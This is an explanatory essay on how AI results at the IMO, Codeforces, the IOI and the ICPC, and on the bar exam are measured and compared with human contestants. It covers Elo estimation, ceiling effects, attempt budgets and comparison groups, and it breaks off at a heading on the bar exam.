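The rules were clearer in 2026. According to an AFP report in The Standard, AI companies received the problems only after the contestants had taken the exam, and had to submit their solutions within a set time, which the report does not specify. Human intervention was forbidden, and the companies sent their solutions to the olympiad's organisers for grading. Huawei's system Celia and dots-note-3.0, a model from Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote), both earned 42 points, as did 7 of the 666 contestants. Richard Chen reports that dots-note-3.0 is the lightest of three versions in its family.

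This arrangement meets several of the previous year's complaints. The companies could not choose when to see the problems and did not pick their own markers. However, the rules as described set no limit on computing or on the number of attempts a system could make before submitting. The olympiad is also not fully separate from the AI industry. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Pro for Gold medal and Mirzakhani award winners* names OpenAI as a "Diamond sponsor" of the IMO Association. Neither of the two full-mark systems was OpenAI's, and there is no sign that the sponsorship influenced any marks, but the arrangement still falls short of the outside arbiter that the 2025 grader had asked for.

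Many more people unofficially tested models on the 2026 problems. Deedy Das, an investor, tried four leading models and reported 42 points for each, including Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), by Cline, which makes a coding assistant, tested eight models and reported 35 points for Kimi K3. The two tests used different set-ups and markers, which apparently caused the 7-point difference.

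| Cline's 2026 test | Points | Price of the best run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | $0.12 |
| Median human contestant | 16 | – |

The prices differ by a factor of about 140, and the cheapest model in the table still cleared the gold cutoff of 29. But Cline ran each model several times and kept its best score on each problem, while the price covers only the single best run, so spending 12 cents on DeepSeek V4 Flash would not reliably produce 30 points. Cline also lists no running times, so readers cannot tell which models would have met the contest's time limit.

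DeepSeek V4 Flash's gold is also fragile, because two fewer points would have lost it. It solved three problems completely, for 21 points, and earned 9 more in partial credit on the other three (4, 3 and 2). Two AI models did the marking, with a third to settle disagreements. Human markers seem to give less partial credit. The British Mathematical Olympiad's list of the UK team's scores includes 14 incomplete answers to those last three problems, which earned 10 points in total and never more than 3 each. But DeepSeek's attempts may have been better than the UK team's.

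### Four perfect exams in a row

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 describes a more careful unofficial test. Claude Opus 5 wrote four independent solutions to each of the six problems, without tools. Three AI models judged each solution, and all 24 met the requirement that all three agree it was correct. Human experts then marked the first solution in the packet for each problem, a selection rule set in advance, and gave all six full marks.

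This is better evidence than the best of several attempts would be, because a failure on any of the 24 would have affected the result. Choosing the sample in advance also prevented Anthropic from giving the human experts only the neatest proofs. Two of the three AI judges were Anthropic's own models, but all three had to agree and human experts checked the sample, so leniency is unlikely to explain the score.

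Four perfect sets leave some uncertainty about how often Claude Opus 5 would earn full marks. A model with a 50% chance of a perfect exam would produce four in a row about 6% of the time (0.5⁴ = 0.0625), so a chance below one half is fairly implausible. But four sets are too few to distinguish a model that succeeds 80% of the time from one that practically always does. Most contestants and most AI entries have only one result per exam, which is even weaker evidence of reliability.

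The conditions also differed from the olympiad's. Anthropic limited each answer to 256,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) and reported no time limit in the card. When an attempt hit the length limit, Anthropic reran it with the model set to think less, whereas a contestant who runs out of time gets no second attempt. One solution needed the rerun.

### No room above 42

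Full marks create a ceiling effect, the loss of information when test-takers score at or near the maximum. A system that can barely solve all six problems and one that could solve much harder ones both get 42 points. In 2026, a score of 42 was higher than those of 98.9% of contestants, or 99.5% if half the ties are counted as lower scores, and no system could have ranked higher on that exam.

Few contestants reach the maximum score of 42. Only 11 of the 666 scored above 38, according to the International Mathematical Olympiad's rankings, and the median was 16, so the exam still works for ranking people. Scores can show which leading AI model is better only if the test includes problems that some of them fail. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 42 at the IMO, but on ArXivMath, a set of questions drawn from recent research papers, Anthropic reports 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 86.7% for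 GPT-5.6 Sol.

The 42-point ceiling also makes it hard to say how much AI systems improved between 2025 and 2026. The increase from 35 to 42 was the largest possible, so the real gain may have been much bigger. The choice of problems may also explain part of the increase. Perfect scores were about equally rare among people in the two years, 5 out of 630 in 2025 and 7 out of 666 in 2026, so the 2026 exam doesn't look much easier for the strongest contestants. But some of the systems that earned full marks in 2026 might have failed to solve Problem 6 from 2025.

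Harder questions can restore the differences between models' scores, but they usually lack human results for comparison. Hundreds of students from more than a hundred countries sit the IMO every year under the same rules. No comparable group takes ArXivMath, which also asks for final answers instead of proofs. Its scores can show that one model outperforms another, but not what percentage of people either model beats.

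## Codeforces ratings and the choice of contests

Codeforces, the largest competitive-programming website, runs contests all year and rates everyone who enters. AI developers convert these ratings into percentiles, a practice that began with AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for solving contest problems. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) puts AlphaCode's successor at the 85th percentile and OpenAI's o3 at the 99.8th, with a rating of 2,724.

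OpenAI estimated that rating from o3's answers to past problems rather than from its performance in live contests. Such estimates can shift by hundreds of points depending on which contests a researcher picks.

A typical Codeforces contest has about five problems and lasts about two hours, according to *FAIR* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI is changing these contests. A program earns credit only if it passes every test, and slow or failed submissions reduce the score. There are four divisions. Division 1 is for people rated at least 1,900, while Divisions 2, 3 and 4 have upper rating limits of about 2,100, 1,600 and 1,400. Some contests combine Divisions 1 and 2 and are open to everyone.

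### How a model gets a rating without competing

Codeforces uses an Elo-type rating, a number for skill that predicts the chance of success. To estimate one for a model, researchers run it on the problems of a past contest, work out its points and insert it into the final standings. They then look for the rating that best explains its rank. If the model has rating r, a person with rating rᵢ should finish ahead of it with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((r − rᵢ)/400)). Adding up these probabilities gives the rank to expect:

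expected rank = sum over all entrants of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((r − rᵢ)/400))

A higher rating always means a better expected rank, so exactly one rating fits the model's actual rank. Suppose 10,000 people enter, all rated 1,200. A model that finishes 10th gets a rating of about 2,400, one that finishes 100th gets about 2,000, and one that finishes 1,000th gets about 1,580.

Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CODEELO*, applied this method to 54 contests from 2024 and averaged the results. OpenAI used a similar method on 12 contests. *Solvita* (2026), which also inserts models into past standings, notes that a rating calculated this way is not an official Codeforces rating. Codeforces updates a person's rating after each contest and has rules about who is eligible.

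Researchers also have to assume how quickly the model submits its solutions. Quan and colleagues assumed that it submits everything within the first minute, so it loses no points for time. OpenAI instead gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved the same problem with the same number of failed attempts. Assuming instant typing can add 200 to 300 points, according to *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a test that medallists from programming olympiads helped to design.

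### Why easy problems cannot fix a rating

*LiveCodeBench Pro* avoids the question of speed by ignoring the standings and using only which problems a model solved. After each contest, Codeforces gives every problem a rating d, chosen so that a contestant with the same rating has a 50% chance of solving it. For a contestant with rating r,

chance of solving = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

With r = 2,000, the chance of solving a problem rated 1,600 is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1), or about 91%, and the chance of solving one rated 2,400 is 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or about 9%. The researchers look for the value of r that makes the model's actual successes and failures most likely.

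This method can estimate a rating only if the model fails to solve at least one problem. A higher rating r means a higher predicted chance of solving each problem, so if the model solved them all, a rating of 3,000 fits the results better than 2,000, and 4,000 fits better still. In that case, the results set a rough lower limit on the rating but no upper limit.

To get a finite rating anyway, *LiveCodeBench Pro* adds a prior, an assumption about which ratings are plausible before seeing any results. The prior is a bell curve around a typical rating. *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026) uses the same approach. The prior does little harm when the problems range from easy to very hard, but it largely determines the result on an easy subset.

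A hypothetical model solves 20 out of 20 problems rated 1,200. Under a prior centred on 1,500 with a standard deviation of 350, its estimated rating is about 1,840. Moving the centre to 2,000 raises the estimate to about 2,085. If the model also attempts 20 problems rated 2,400 and solves two, the two priors give about 1,970 and 2,030. The gap between the estimates shrinks from roughly 245 points to 60 because the failures on hard problems provide information that the easy problems lacked.

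### Three sources of error in *When Elo Lies*

Published Codeforces ratings for DeepSeek-R1 differ widely. According to *When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the model's developer first reported 2,029 and later 1,530 for the same version. *LiveCodeBench Pro* lists it at 1,442. These ratings correspond to the 98th, 87th and 82nd percentiles in the table that Quan and colleagues compiled from Codeforces users' ratings.

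*When Elo Lies* tests three possible sources of gaps like the one between DeepSeek's two figures, though it does not establish what caused that particular gap. The researchers collected 79 contests from 2025 and kept the 37 for which they could check answers to every problem, 260 problems in all. Codeforces keeps its official tests secret, so they had a language model write new test inputs. Weak tests can let a wrong program pass, which would raise a model's rating. They then rated five models, including DeepSeek V3.1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, on eight of the contests, two from each division.

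The first source of error is the order of submissions. When a model writes several programs for a problem, each failed program submitted before a correct one incurs a penalty. In an extreme case, changing the order from worst to best raised one model's rating in one contest by 394 points. For DeepSeek V3.1, the average gain was 17 points with three programs per problem and 70 with nine.

Chance also affects ratings, because a model can solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. The researchers ran each model three times on the same eight contests. MiniMax-M2's average rating was 1,832 on its best run and 1,483 on its worst, a difference of 349 points, while Kimi K2's best and worst averages were within 30 points of each other. Ratings for a single contest can vary more. DeepSeek V3.1's rating for one Division 1 contest differed by 1,348 points between a run in which it solved one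 problem and a run in which it solved none.

The choice of division changed average ratings the most. DeepSeek V3.1 averaged 2,070 in Division 2 but 948 in Division 4, which has the easiest problems. A difference of 1,122 points is enough to separate an expert from a beginner.

### How an easier contest can lower a rating

The rank formula can give a model a lower rating on easier problems. In the invented contest with 10,000 people rated 1,200, a model that finishes first gets about 2,800. If it misses one problem that 1,000 of them solve, it drops to about 1,000th place and its rating falls to 1,580. In Division 1, it could fail most of the problems, finish in the middle of the field and still get a rating above 1,900, because everyone around it is rated at least 1,900.

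Other tests often show the opposite pattern, with higher ratings in the easier divisions:

| Model | Test | Div. 4 | Div. 3 | Div. 2 | Div. 1 | Div. 1 + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | *CODEELO* | 1,792 | 1,906 | 1,541 | – | 1,197 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | *LiveCodeBench Pro* | 1,502 | 1,522 | 1,191 | 1,319 | 1,055 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | *LiveCodeBench Pro* | 1,695 | 1,834 | 1,433 | 1,402 | 1,580 |
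| o4-mini-high | *LiveCodeBench Pro* | 2,052 | 2,091 | 2,174 | 2,040 | 1,840 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | *When Elo Lies* | 948 | – | 2,070 | 1,004 | – |

Easier contests mostly require standard techniques, which models handle well, while harder ones require original ideas. Quan and colleagues suggest that a model usually does best in contests that match its level. This is consistent with the results for o4-mini-high, the strongest model in the table, whose rating peaks in Division 2, but not with those for DeepSeek V3.1, which did badly in both the easiest division and the hardest.

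Luck probably explains part of DeepSeek V3.1's pattern, because there were only two contests per division. Quan and colleagues found that most models' ratings vary from contest to contest with a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points. Averaging over 54 contests cuts the uncertainty to about 50 points, but an average of two contests is uncertain by roughly 280, and the difference between two such averages by about 400. The gap of 1,122 points is also the largest the researchers found among five models and four divisions, and the largest of many noisy differences tends to overstate the typical one.

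The larger tests confirm that the choice of division affects ratings, but 1,122 points is a poor estimate of the effect. For the models in *CODEELO* and *LiveCodeBench Pro* shown above, the gap between the best and worst division ranges from about 330 to 710 points, which is still enough to change which of two models looks stronger.

Developers have used different contest divisions to rate their models. Quan and colleagues left out Division 1 because most models in 2024 could not solve even its simplest problems. OpenAI used Division 2 problems during training, found that its models did very well on them, and based its published ratings on Division 1 and combined contests. Both choices are reasonable for the models being rated, but as a result the ratings in the two papers are not directly comparable.

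### One rating, several percentiles

Turning a rating into a percentile also requires choosing which users to count. Quan and colleagues used the public ratings of Codeforces users in November 2024, while OpenAI refers to a leaderboard of active participants. The table below lists the ratings and percentiles that OpenAI published, along with each rating's percentile in Quan and colleagues' table.

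| Model | Rating | OpenAI's percentile | Percentile in *CODEELO*'s table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11 | 31 |
| o1-preview | 1,258 | 62 | 63 |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89 | 92 |
| o3 | 2,724 | 99.8 | above 99 |

GPT-4o beats 11% of people by OpenAI's count and 31% by the count that uses a wider group. Part of the reason is probably that the wider group includes many people who tried a contest or two and left with a low rating. This can't explain the whole gap, because removing those people should also lower o1-preview's percentile, which hardly changes. At the top, the two counts differ by only a few percentage points, but small differences matter more there. For o1, 11% of people are ahead by OpenAI's count and 8% by the wider one.

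The entrants in a particular contest can be far stronger than Codeforces users as a whole. Entering Division 1 requires a rating of 1,900, which is higher than about 96% of users in Quan and colleagues' table. A model could therefore finish near the bottom of a Division 1 contest and still rank in the top few percent of Codeforces users. Calling it "better than 96% of programmers" would go beyond that comparison, since most programmers never enter these contests.

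OpenAI also compared o3 with people who had entered at least 8 of its 12 test contests. o3 solved 73 of the 102 problems listed in the paper, or 72%, while the very best people solved more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered. OpenAI estimates from both the rating and the solve rate that o3 would rank among the top 200 active participants. Together they are stronger support than a rating alone, because the solve rate doesn't depend on the Elo formula.

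### Attempts and tools

A rating also depends on how many submissions a model may make per problem. Quan and colleagues allowed eight, as did *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). OpenAI allowed ten, following AlphaCode, and counted a problem as solved if any passed.

o3 could submit at most ten programs per problem, but it generated 1,162 for each, and a learned scoring function ranked them to select which to submit. On one problem, only 6 of the 1,162 were correct, so ten random picks would have included a correct one about 5% of the time. OpenAI's ranking put a correct program first. Choosing well is a real ability, but a person who solves that problem in a contest doesn't write a thousand programs first.

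In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, allowing ten attempts per problem instead of one raised the rating of o4-mini, at its medium setting and without tools, from 1,793 to 2,334. OpenAI had reported 2,719 for o4-mini with several attempts and the ability to run its code. The researchers suspect that tools account for most of the remaining gap of about 400 points, since a model that can run its code can catch errors before submitting. That is plausible, though OpenAI may also have used different contests.

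### Uneven results behind a good rating

People with the same rating tend to have similar strengths, but a model with that rating may be very good at some problems and poor at others. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example. It tested models on 40 past contests from AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest website. Programs in these contests compete for the best score on problems such as delivery routing, where nobody knows the perfect answer. With four hours to improve its programs, o4-mini-high earned an AtCoder rating of 2,104, in the top 11.8% of people, but its average performance across the contests was only in the top 22.3%.

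The gap arises because AtCoder's rating for these contests rewards high scores without penalising low ones, which gives people a reason to take risks. The model benefited from this rule because a few of its results were outstanding. It scored 2,400 or more in 5% of contests, compared with 4% for people with similar ratings. But it reached 1,600 in only 32.5% of contests, compared with 56.2% for those people. In that respect it resembled people rated between 1,600 and 1,700. Imajuku and colleagues therefore recommend comparing AI systems by average performance.

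Codeforces estimates for models usually come from an average or a fit to all the problems, so AtCoder's rule does not inflate them, but they can still hide weaknesses. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, o4-mini-high performed above the grandmaster rating of 2,400 on combinatorics problems but at only about 1,500 on interactive problems, where a program has to exchange messages with the judge. OpenAI had left out one contest because it contained an interactive problem that was inconvenient to grade. If o3 shared o4-mini-high's weakness, leaving out that contest raised o3's rating, though probably not by much.

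### From 2,116 to 3,455

In 2025, many people saw *LiveCodeBench Pro* as evidence that models remained far below the best human programmers. It sorted problems by difficulty rating into easy (up to 2,000), medium (up to 3,000) and hard. The best of the 20 models, o4-mini-high, solved 83% of the easy problems and 53% of the medium ones, for an overall rating of 2,116. None of the models solved a hard problem.

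The score of 0% on hard problems is less damning than it sounds. By the solving formula, a person rated 2,116 has less than a 1% chance of solving any problem rated above 3,000, so failing all of them is expected at that rating. The researchers placed o4-mini-high in the top 1.5% of contestants despite that score.

Those results are now out of date. By August 2025, GPT-5 was solving 5.9% of the hard problems, according to Pan and colleagues. In February 2026, the Codeforces user dhuamanilu (2026) drew attention to the 3,455 rating of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, achieved without tools. The highest Codeforces tier, "legendary grandmaster", starts at 3,000. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports that an AI system later that year outscored every human contestant at the International Olympiad in Informatics.

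The figure of 3,455 comes from a test on 222 Codeforces problems of medium difficulty and above, from contests between April and October 2025, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think model evaluation*. Leaving out easy problems removes any careless mistakes the model might make on them, which would count against a person in a contest. Such a mistake would lower a strong model's rating a lot, because the solving formula treats it as extremely unlikely. Leaving out easy problems is still less harmful than leaving out hard ones, since a strong model gains almost nothing by solving them.

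Contests may also be changing in response to AI. *LiveCodeBench Pro* reports that the ratings of three leading models fell sharply on newer contests, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nearly 600 points within a few rounds. It suggests that contest organisers had begun to favour problems that are hard for models, to discourage cheating. Pan and colleagues later interviewed seven people who write contest problems, and three said that an easy problem should be replaced if an AI model can solve it instantly. The same model would get a lower rating on such contests than on older ones, because they leave out problems it would have solved.

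Cheating can also distort the human results that models are compared with. Codeforces announced rules on AI use in September 2024, but they are hard to enforce because people compete from home. If some entrants secretly use AI, a model ranked against them is partly competing with other models, and its estimated rating will be too low.

There is also little room to measure progress at the top of the scale. The highest human rating in Quan and colleagues' 2024 table was 4,009, and by the Elo formula a model rated 3,455 would beat that person in about 4% of contests. But the hardest Codeforces problems are rated about 3,500, and the same model should solve 44% of those. A model that solved all of them would have no failures to limit its estimated rating, like the invented model with its 20 easy problems.

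## Medals at programming contests and the number of attempts

Whether a model earns a medal at a programming contest can depend on how many submissions it is allowed. In 2024, OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of its o1 model trained for the contest, in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). With the 50 submissions per problem that contestants get, o1-ioi scored 213 points, which put it at the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

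An attempt budget is the number of answers a system may generate or submit for one problem, and a system can generate far more than it submits. o3 wrote more than a thousand programs for each Codeforces problem but submitted at most ten. The IOI limits submissions but not the number of programs a system writes and discards.

### What a wrong submission costs

IOI contestants work alone on six problems, three on each of two days, with five hours per day. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks with easier or harder limits on the input, so a program that is too slow for the largest inputs can still earn some points. Contestants keep their best score on each subtask, so a wrong submission uses one of their 50 tries but doesn't lower their score.

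The other major contest is the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). Teams of three university students share one computer for five hours, and a program earns credit only if it passes every test. Teams rank by the number of problems solved. Ties go to the team with the lowest penalty time, which is the sum, over the problems it solved, of the time taken to solve each one plus 20 minutes for every earlier wrong submission on that problem. The top four teams get gold, the next four silver and the next four bronze.

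On the 2025 scoreboard hosted by UT Austin (2025), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has nine solved problems, at times that add up to 943 minutes. Nine wrong submissions on those problems added 180 minutes, for a total of 1,123. MIT also made two wrong submissions on a problem it never solved, which added no time. Wrong submissions can lower a team's place among teams that solved the same number of problems, but they can't put it behind a team that solved fewer.

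### From 10,000 programs to 50

In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI explains how o1-ioi chose its submissions. The system treated each subtask as a separate problem and wrote 10,000 programs for each one. Elsewhere in the paper, OpenAI gives the figure as 10,000 per problem, which would mean several times fewer programs. The model then wrote 256 random test inputs for each subtask, and the system grouped programs that gave identical outputs on all of them into clusters, since correct programs usually agree with each other but programs can be wrong in many ways.

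Next, the system scored each cluster using a learned estimate of each program's quality, and deducted points for failing the example tests in the problem statement or making errors on the model's own tests. It submitted the best program from the best cluster, then lowered that cluster's score after each try so that it wouldn't spend all 50 submissions on one idea. Once it had solved an easy subtask, it used that solution to rule out programs for the harder ones.

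Choosing 50 programs at random would have scored 156 points on average, so the selection method added 57. Submitting all the candidates added another 149. The selection method therefore captured only a little over a quarter of the points available above the random score.

*Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025), a benchmark from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, lists the 2024 medal cutoffs as 217 points for bronze, 289 for silver and 360 for gold. o1-ioi scored four points below the bronze cutoff under the contest's rules, and two points above the gold cutoff without the submission limit. No contestant could have made 10,000 submissions. Under the 2026 rules, which allow one per minute, making that many for a single problem would take almost a week.

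OpenAI later had o3 write 1,024 programs for each of the same six problems. It submitted the 50 programs per problem that had taken the most compute to generate, a far simpler selection rule than o1-ioi's. o3 scored 395.64, well above the gold cutoff, within the contest's submission limit.

o3 does part of the selection that was previously done outside the model. While working on an answer, it often writes a slow but simple program, compares that program's outputs with those of its faster solution, and fixes the differences. One attempt by o3 can therefore include several drafts and a round of testing, so even a limit of one attempt allows different amounts of work for different models.

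### The chance of at least one success

If a system solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.02, one attempt succeeds 2% of the time, ten attempts 18% and fifty attempts 64%. The formula also shows why 10,000 submissions helped o1-ioi so much. If one program in 2,000 is correct, the chance of submitting at least one correct program is 2.5% with 50 random submissions and over 99% with 10,000.

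Assuming that attempts are independent overstates the benefit of extra attempts, because a model that misreads a problem once will often misread it again. Using a model's average success rate in the formula is also a mistake, because the success rate varies between problems. Suppose a model has a 20% chance per attempt of solving one problem in ten and no chance of solving the other nine. Its average success rate is 2%, for which the formula gives 64% of problems solved after fifty attempts, but the model will solve only about 10%.

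*Humanity's Last Code Exam* shows how large this error can be. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its high setting, solved 25% of past ICPC problems in a single attempt. The formula predicts 77% for five attempts, but the model solved 44%. The extra attempts helped much less than they would have if every problem had been equally hard for the model.

Attempts that respond to feedback need a different measure, because the second attempt depends on the first and the success rate can rise from one attempt to the next. *ICPC-Eval*, a benchmark of 118 problems from recent ICPC contests, measures how well a model improves its program after seeing the results of running it.

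### Recognising the correct program

The formula gives the chance that at least one candidate program is correct, but someone or something still has to identify it. In a contest, the judge does this for the contestant, up to the submission limit. A programmer at work usually has no such judge.

Models are not especially good at judging their own programs. The Huawei researchers asked twelve models whether their answers were correct and measured how often a correct program got a higher rating than a wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. o4-mini, the best of the twelve at solving the problems, scored 0.63. An older version of ChatGPT scored highest, at 0.84, but it solved so few problems that this figure is probably based on fewer than 20 correct programs.

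*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (September 2026) allows a more direct estimate of how much poor recognition lowers a score. The paper describes training two of Nvidia's Nemotron models on programming problems and testing them on the 2025 IOI, where a gold medal required 438.3 points. For each problem, a model writes up to 200 programs, and the system submits 10 that differ from each other as much as possible. The model then sees the subtask scores and three of the earlier programs, and writes another 200. Five such rounds use up the 50 submissions allowed for each problem.

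| Points at IOI 2025 | One program per problem | 10 submitted out of 200 | 50 submitted over five rounds | Best of 200, all scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano-CC (smaller model) | 291 | 361 | 468 | 461 |
| Ultra-CC (larger model) | 304 | 344 | 502 | 505 |

Ultra-CC gets 505 points, well above the gold cutoff, if the judge scores all 200 of its programs for each problem. When the system has to pick 10 of them without feedback, the score drops to 344, far below the cutoff. Five rounds of feedback recover almost all of the lost points but require up to 1,000 programs per problem.

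Contestants see the same subtask scores, so using them is fair. But much of the gain depends on a judge that awards partial credit. On the 2025 ICPC problems, where the judge only accepts or rejects a program, later rounds raised Ultra-CC's average from 9.0 to 9.6 solved problems and then brought no further improvement.

### Medal scores with few complete solutions

*Humanity's Last Code Exam* contains 235 problems, 89 from the IOI and 146 from the ICPC World Finals, set between 2010 and 2024. It collected five answers per problem from each model and compared the best results with each year's medal cutoffs. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached bronze level at five IOIs and silver level at one, but solved only 5.4% of the IOI problems on a single attempt.

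The researchers attribute this contrast to inconsistency, saying that the models can solve the problems but rarely do so on the first try. Partial credit is probably at least as important. Any score below 100 is a failure in the 5.4% figure, while medal totals include every point earned. In 2023, 153 out of 600 points were enough for bronze, and a contestant could earn that many without completely solving any problem.

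Gemini also cleared the medal cutoffs only narrowly. Its best-of-five score for 2020 was 237, one point above the bronze cutoff, and its score for 2021 was 292, three points above the silver cutoff. With one answer per problem, it would quite likely have missed both cutoffs.

Of the ICPC problems from 2012, o4-mini solved eight, one more than gold required, but the filtering of the problem set sometimes worked against the models. The researchers excluded interactive problems and those with missing test data, so only five problems remain from the 2018 finals. They kept the medal cutoffs from the full contest, and bronze that year required seven solved problems, so no model could have earned a medal.

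### The 2025 contests

OpenAI returned to the IOI in 2025 with a combination of general-purpose models instead of a model trained for the contest. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*, the system kept to the 50-submission limit and the five hours per day, and finished behind only five of the 330 contestants. That is about the 98th percentile, up from the 49th a year earlier.

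OpenAI took part online, which limits what outsiders can verify. According to the organising committee's minutes, published by the IOI (2025), staff watched the one AI company that competed on site and could check, for example, that it had no internet access. Two others competed remotely, starting an hour after the contestants, and the committee had to rely on "the honour system" for their conduct. Its draft rules required online entrants to say publicly that nobody had checked for human help.

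The same draft rules made companies wait a week before announcing results, to avoid distracting from the students, and asked them to get the organisers' approval for each announcement. The rules covered human help, time and submissions, but set no limit on computing or on the number of programs a system could write before submitting. Even a fully supervised result could therefore have come after any number of unsubmitted attempts.

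At the ICPC World Finals that year, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, and the best human team solved 11. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 in a combined 677 minutes, which Google DeepMind (2025) says would have placed it second. Neither system competed alongside the teams, but the organisers supervised both, according to VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition show enterprise AI*.

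| ICPC World Finals 2025 | Problems solved | Submissions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 | 17 |
| MIT (eighth place) | 9 | 20 |

The submission counts for the AI systems come from a discussion started by the Codeforces user jonathanirvings. OpenAI's first submission was correct on 11 of the 12 problems, and the last problem took nine submissions. Willison reports that GPT-5 solved the 11 and an experimental model solved the last. Neither company needed an unusual number of submissions to win.

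Less is known about what the systems did in private. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* relays OpenAI's statement that its system worked under the same conditions as the students, with the same PDF of problems and the same five hours. But a commenter in the Codeforces discussion quotes an announcement that the company "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment". Other commenters ask how many programs the systems generated and what they cost, and nobody there has an answer.

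Both OpenAI's models and the human teams could run their code. Each team had three people sharing one computer, so they had to decide which problem to code first, whereas an AI system can work on all 12 at once. One commenter suggests that OpenAI did this, since it would explain why several solutions arrived close together.

### Above the top contestant in 2026

The 2026 IOI in Tashkent had 386 contestants from 97 countries, according to Euronews' *From code to reasoning* (2026). The winner, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). The Nemotron researchers ran a version of Ultra-CC during the contest, before the problems became public. It scored 535.4, and the gold medal threshold was 361.12.

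The run used the IOI's own submission platform and kept to the contest's limits on time, internet access and submissions. The IOI did not supervise the run or include it in the rankings. For each problem, the system wrote up to 1,800 programs (200 in each of the first four rounds and 1,000 in the last) and submitted at most 50.

After the contest, the researchers ran their standard method, with its smaller budget, five more times on the same problems. It averaged 521.72 points, which was more than Xu, the best human contestant, scored. The scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, however, and the lowest would have placed just behind Xu. Every run cleared the gold medal cutoff by more than 130 points.

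The 2026 ICPC World Finals have no results yet. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* gave the dates as 15 to 20 November 2026, but the ICPC now lists the finals for April 2027.

### Extra contestants or cheap drafts

One objection to giving a model many attempts is that they amount to extra contestants, as Riehl argued about choosing the best of many proofs at the IMO. The Huawei researchers expect that allowing more than five answers per problem would raise the models' scores, but they also doubt that the comparison with people would be fair, because people cannot write code that fast.

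The analogy somewhat overstates the advantage. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so 200 of them add less than 200 different students would.

The opposing view is that someone who needs a working program cares about the price and the wait, and has little reason to mind how many drafts the system discarded. Counting attempts can also mislead, because their prices differ widely between models. In the Huawei test, Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $758 and o4-mini $78 for the same number of problems and answers. A rule giving each model five attempts would therefore allow Gemini almost ten times the budget.

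For the live contest, the Nemotron researchers accepted a weaker model in exchange for more attempts within the time limit. They compressed Ultra-CC, which lowered its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% but let it write programs 3.7 times as fast.

The cost argument is sound where checking solutions takes little work, as in a contest. Elsewhere, the cost of a solution has to include the work of finding the correct draft, which the price of the computing leaves out. The argument also does little to justify a claim about rank. The live run used up to 760 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, or at most 7,600 processor-hours over the two contest days, compared with ten hours of work by one student. The researchers call the run a comparison under the same time and submission limits "rather than an equal-resource comparison".

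The IOI scientific committee's two goals for AI entries are to keep them from disturbing the students' contest and to rule out cheating. It recommends accepting only on-site results as official. In a 2025 straw poll, delegates backed the idea of an AI competition by 32 to 1, with a strong push to hold it only on site. The IOI's *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings* describe the committee's interest in running one in 2026 as "cautious but open" and mention that AI entrants might have to pay extra costs, but they do not mention a limit on private attempts.

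## GPT-4's 90th percentile on the bar exam, and lawyers as a baseline

GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam, which law graduates in most American states must pass before they can practise, depends on which of several groups of test-takers it is compared with. Its score of about 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam is near the 90th percentile of one group and at about the 45th percentile of another. A programming olympiad, by contrast, has an obvious comparison group, the people who entered it that year.

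### Two days in July or February

*GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) describes a 12-hour exam over two days. On the first day, candidates write six essays in three hours and complete two practical tasks in another three, such as drafting a memo from a file of documents and a small library of legal sources. On the second day, they answer 200 multiple-choice questions in six hours. The written and multiple-choice parts are worth 200 points each, and a strong score on one can make up for a weak score on the other. Each state sets its own pass mark, usually between 260 and 270.

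The bar exam is held every July and February, and many people who fail in July try again in February. Martínez reports that 426 of the 710 people who took the Illinois exam in February 2021 were repeating it. Repeaters also do worse, with 35% passing in Illinois in February 2023, compared with 62% of first-timers. The median score on the Illinois charts that Martínez used was about 282 in July and 264 in February.

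### How 297 points became the top 10%

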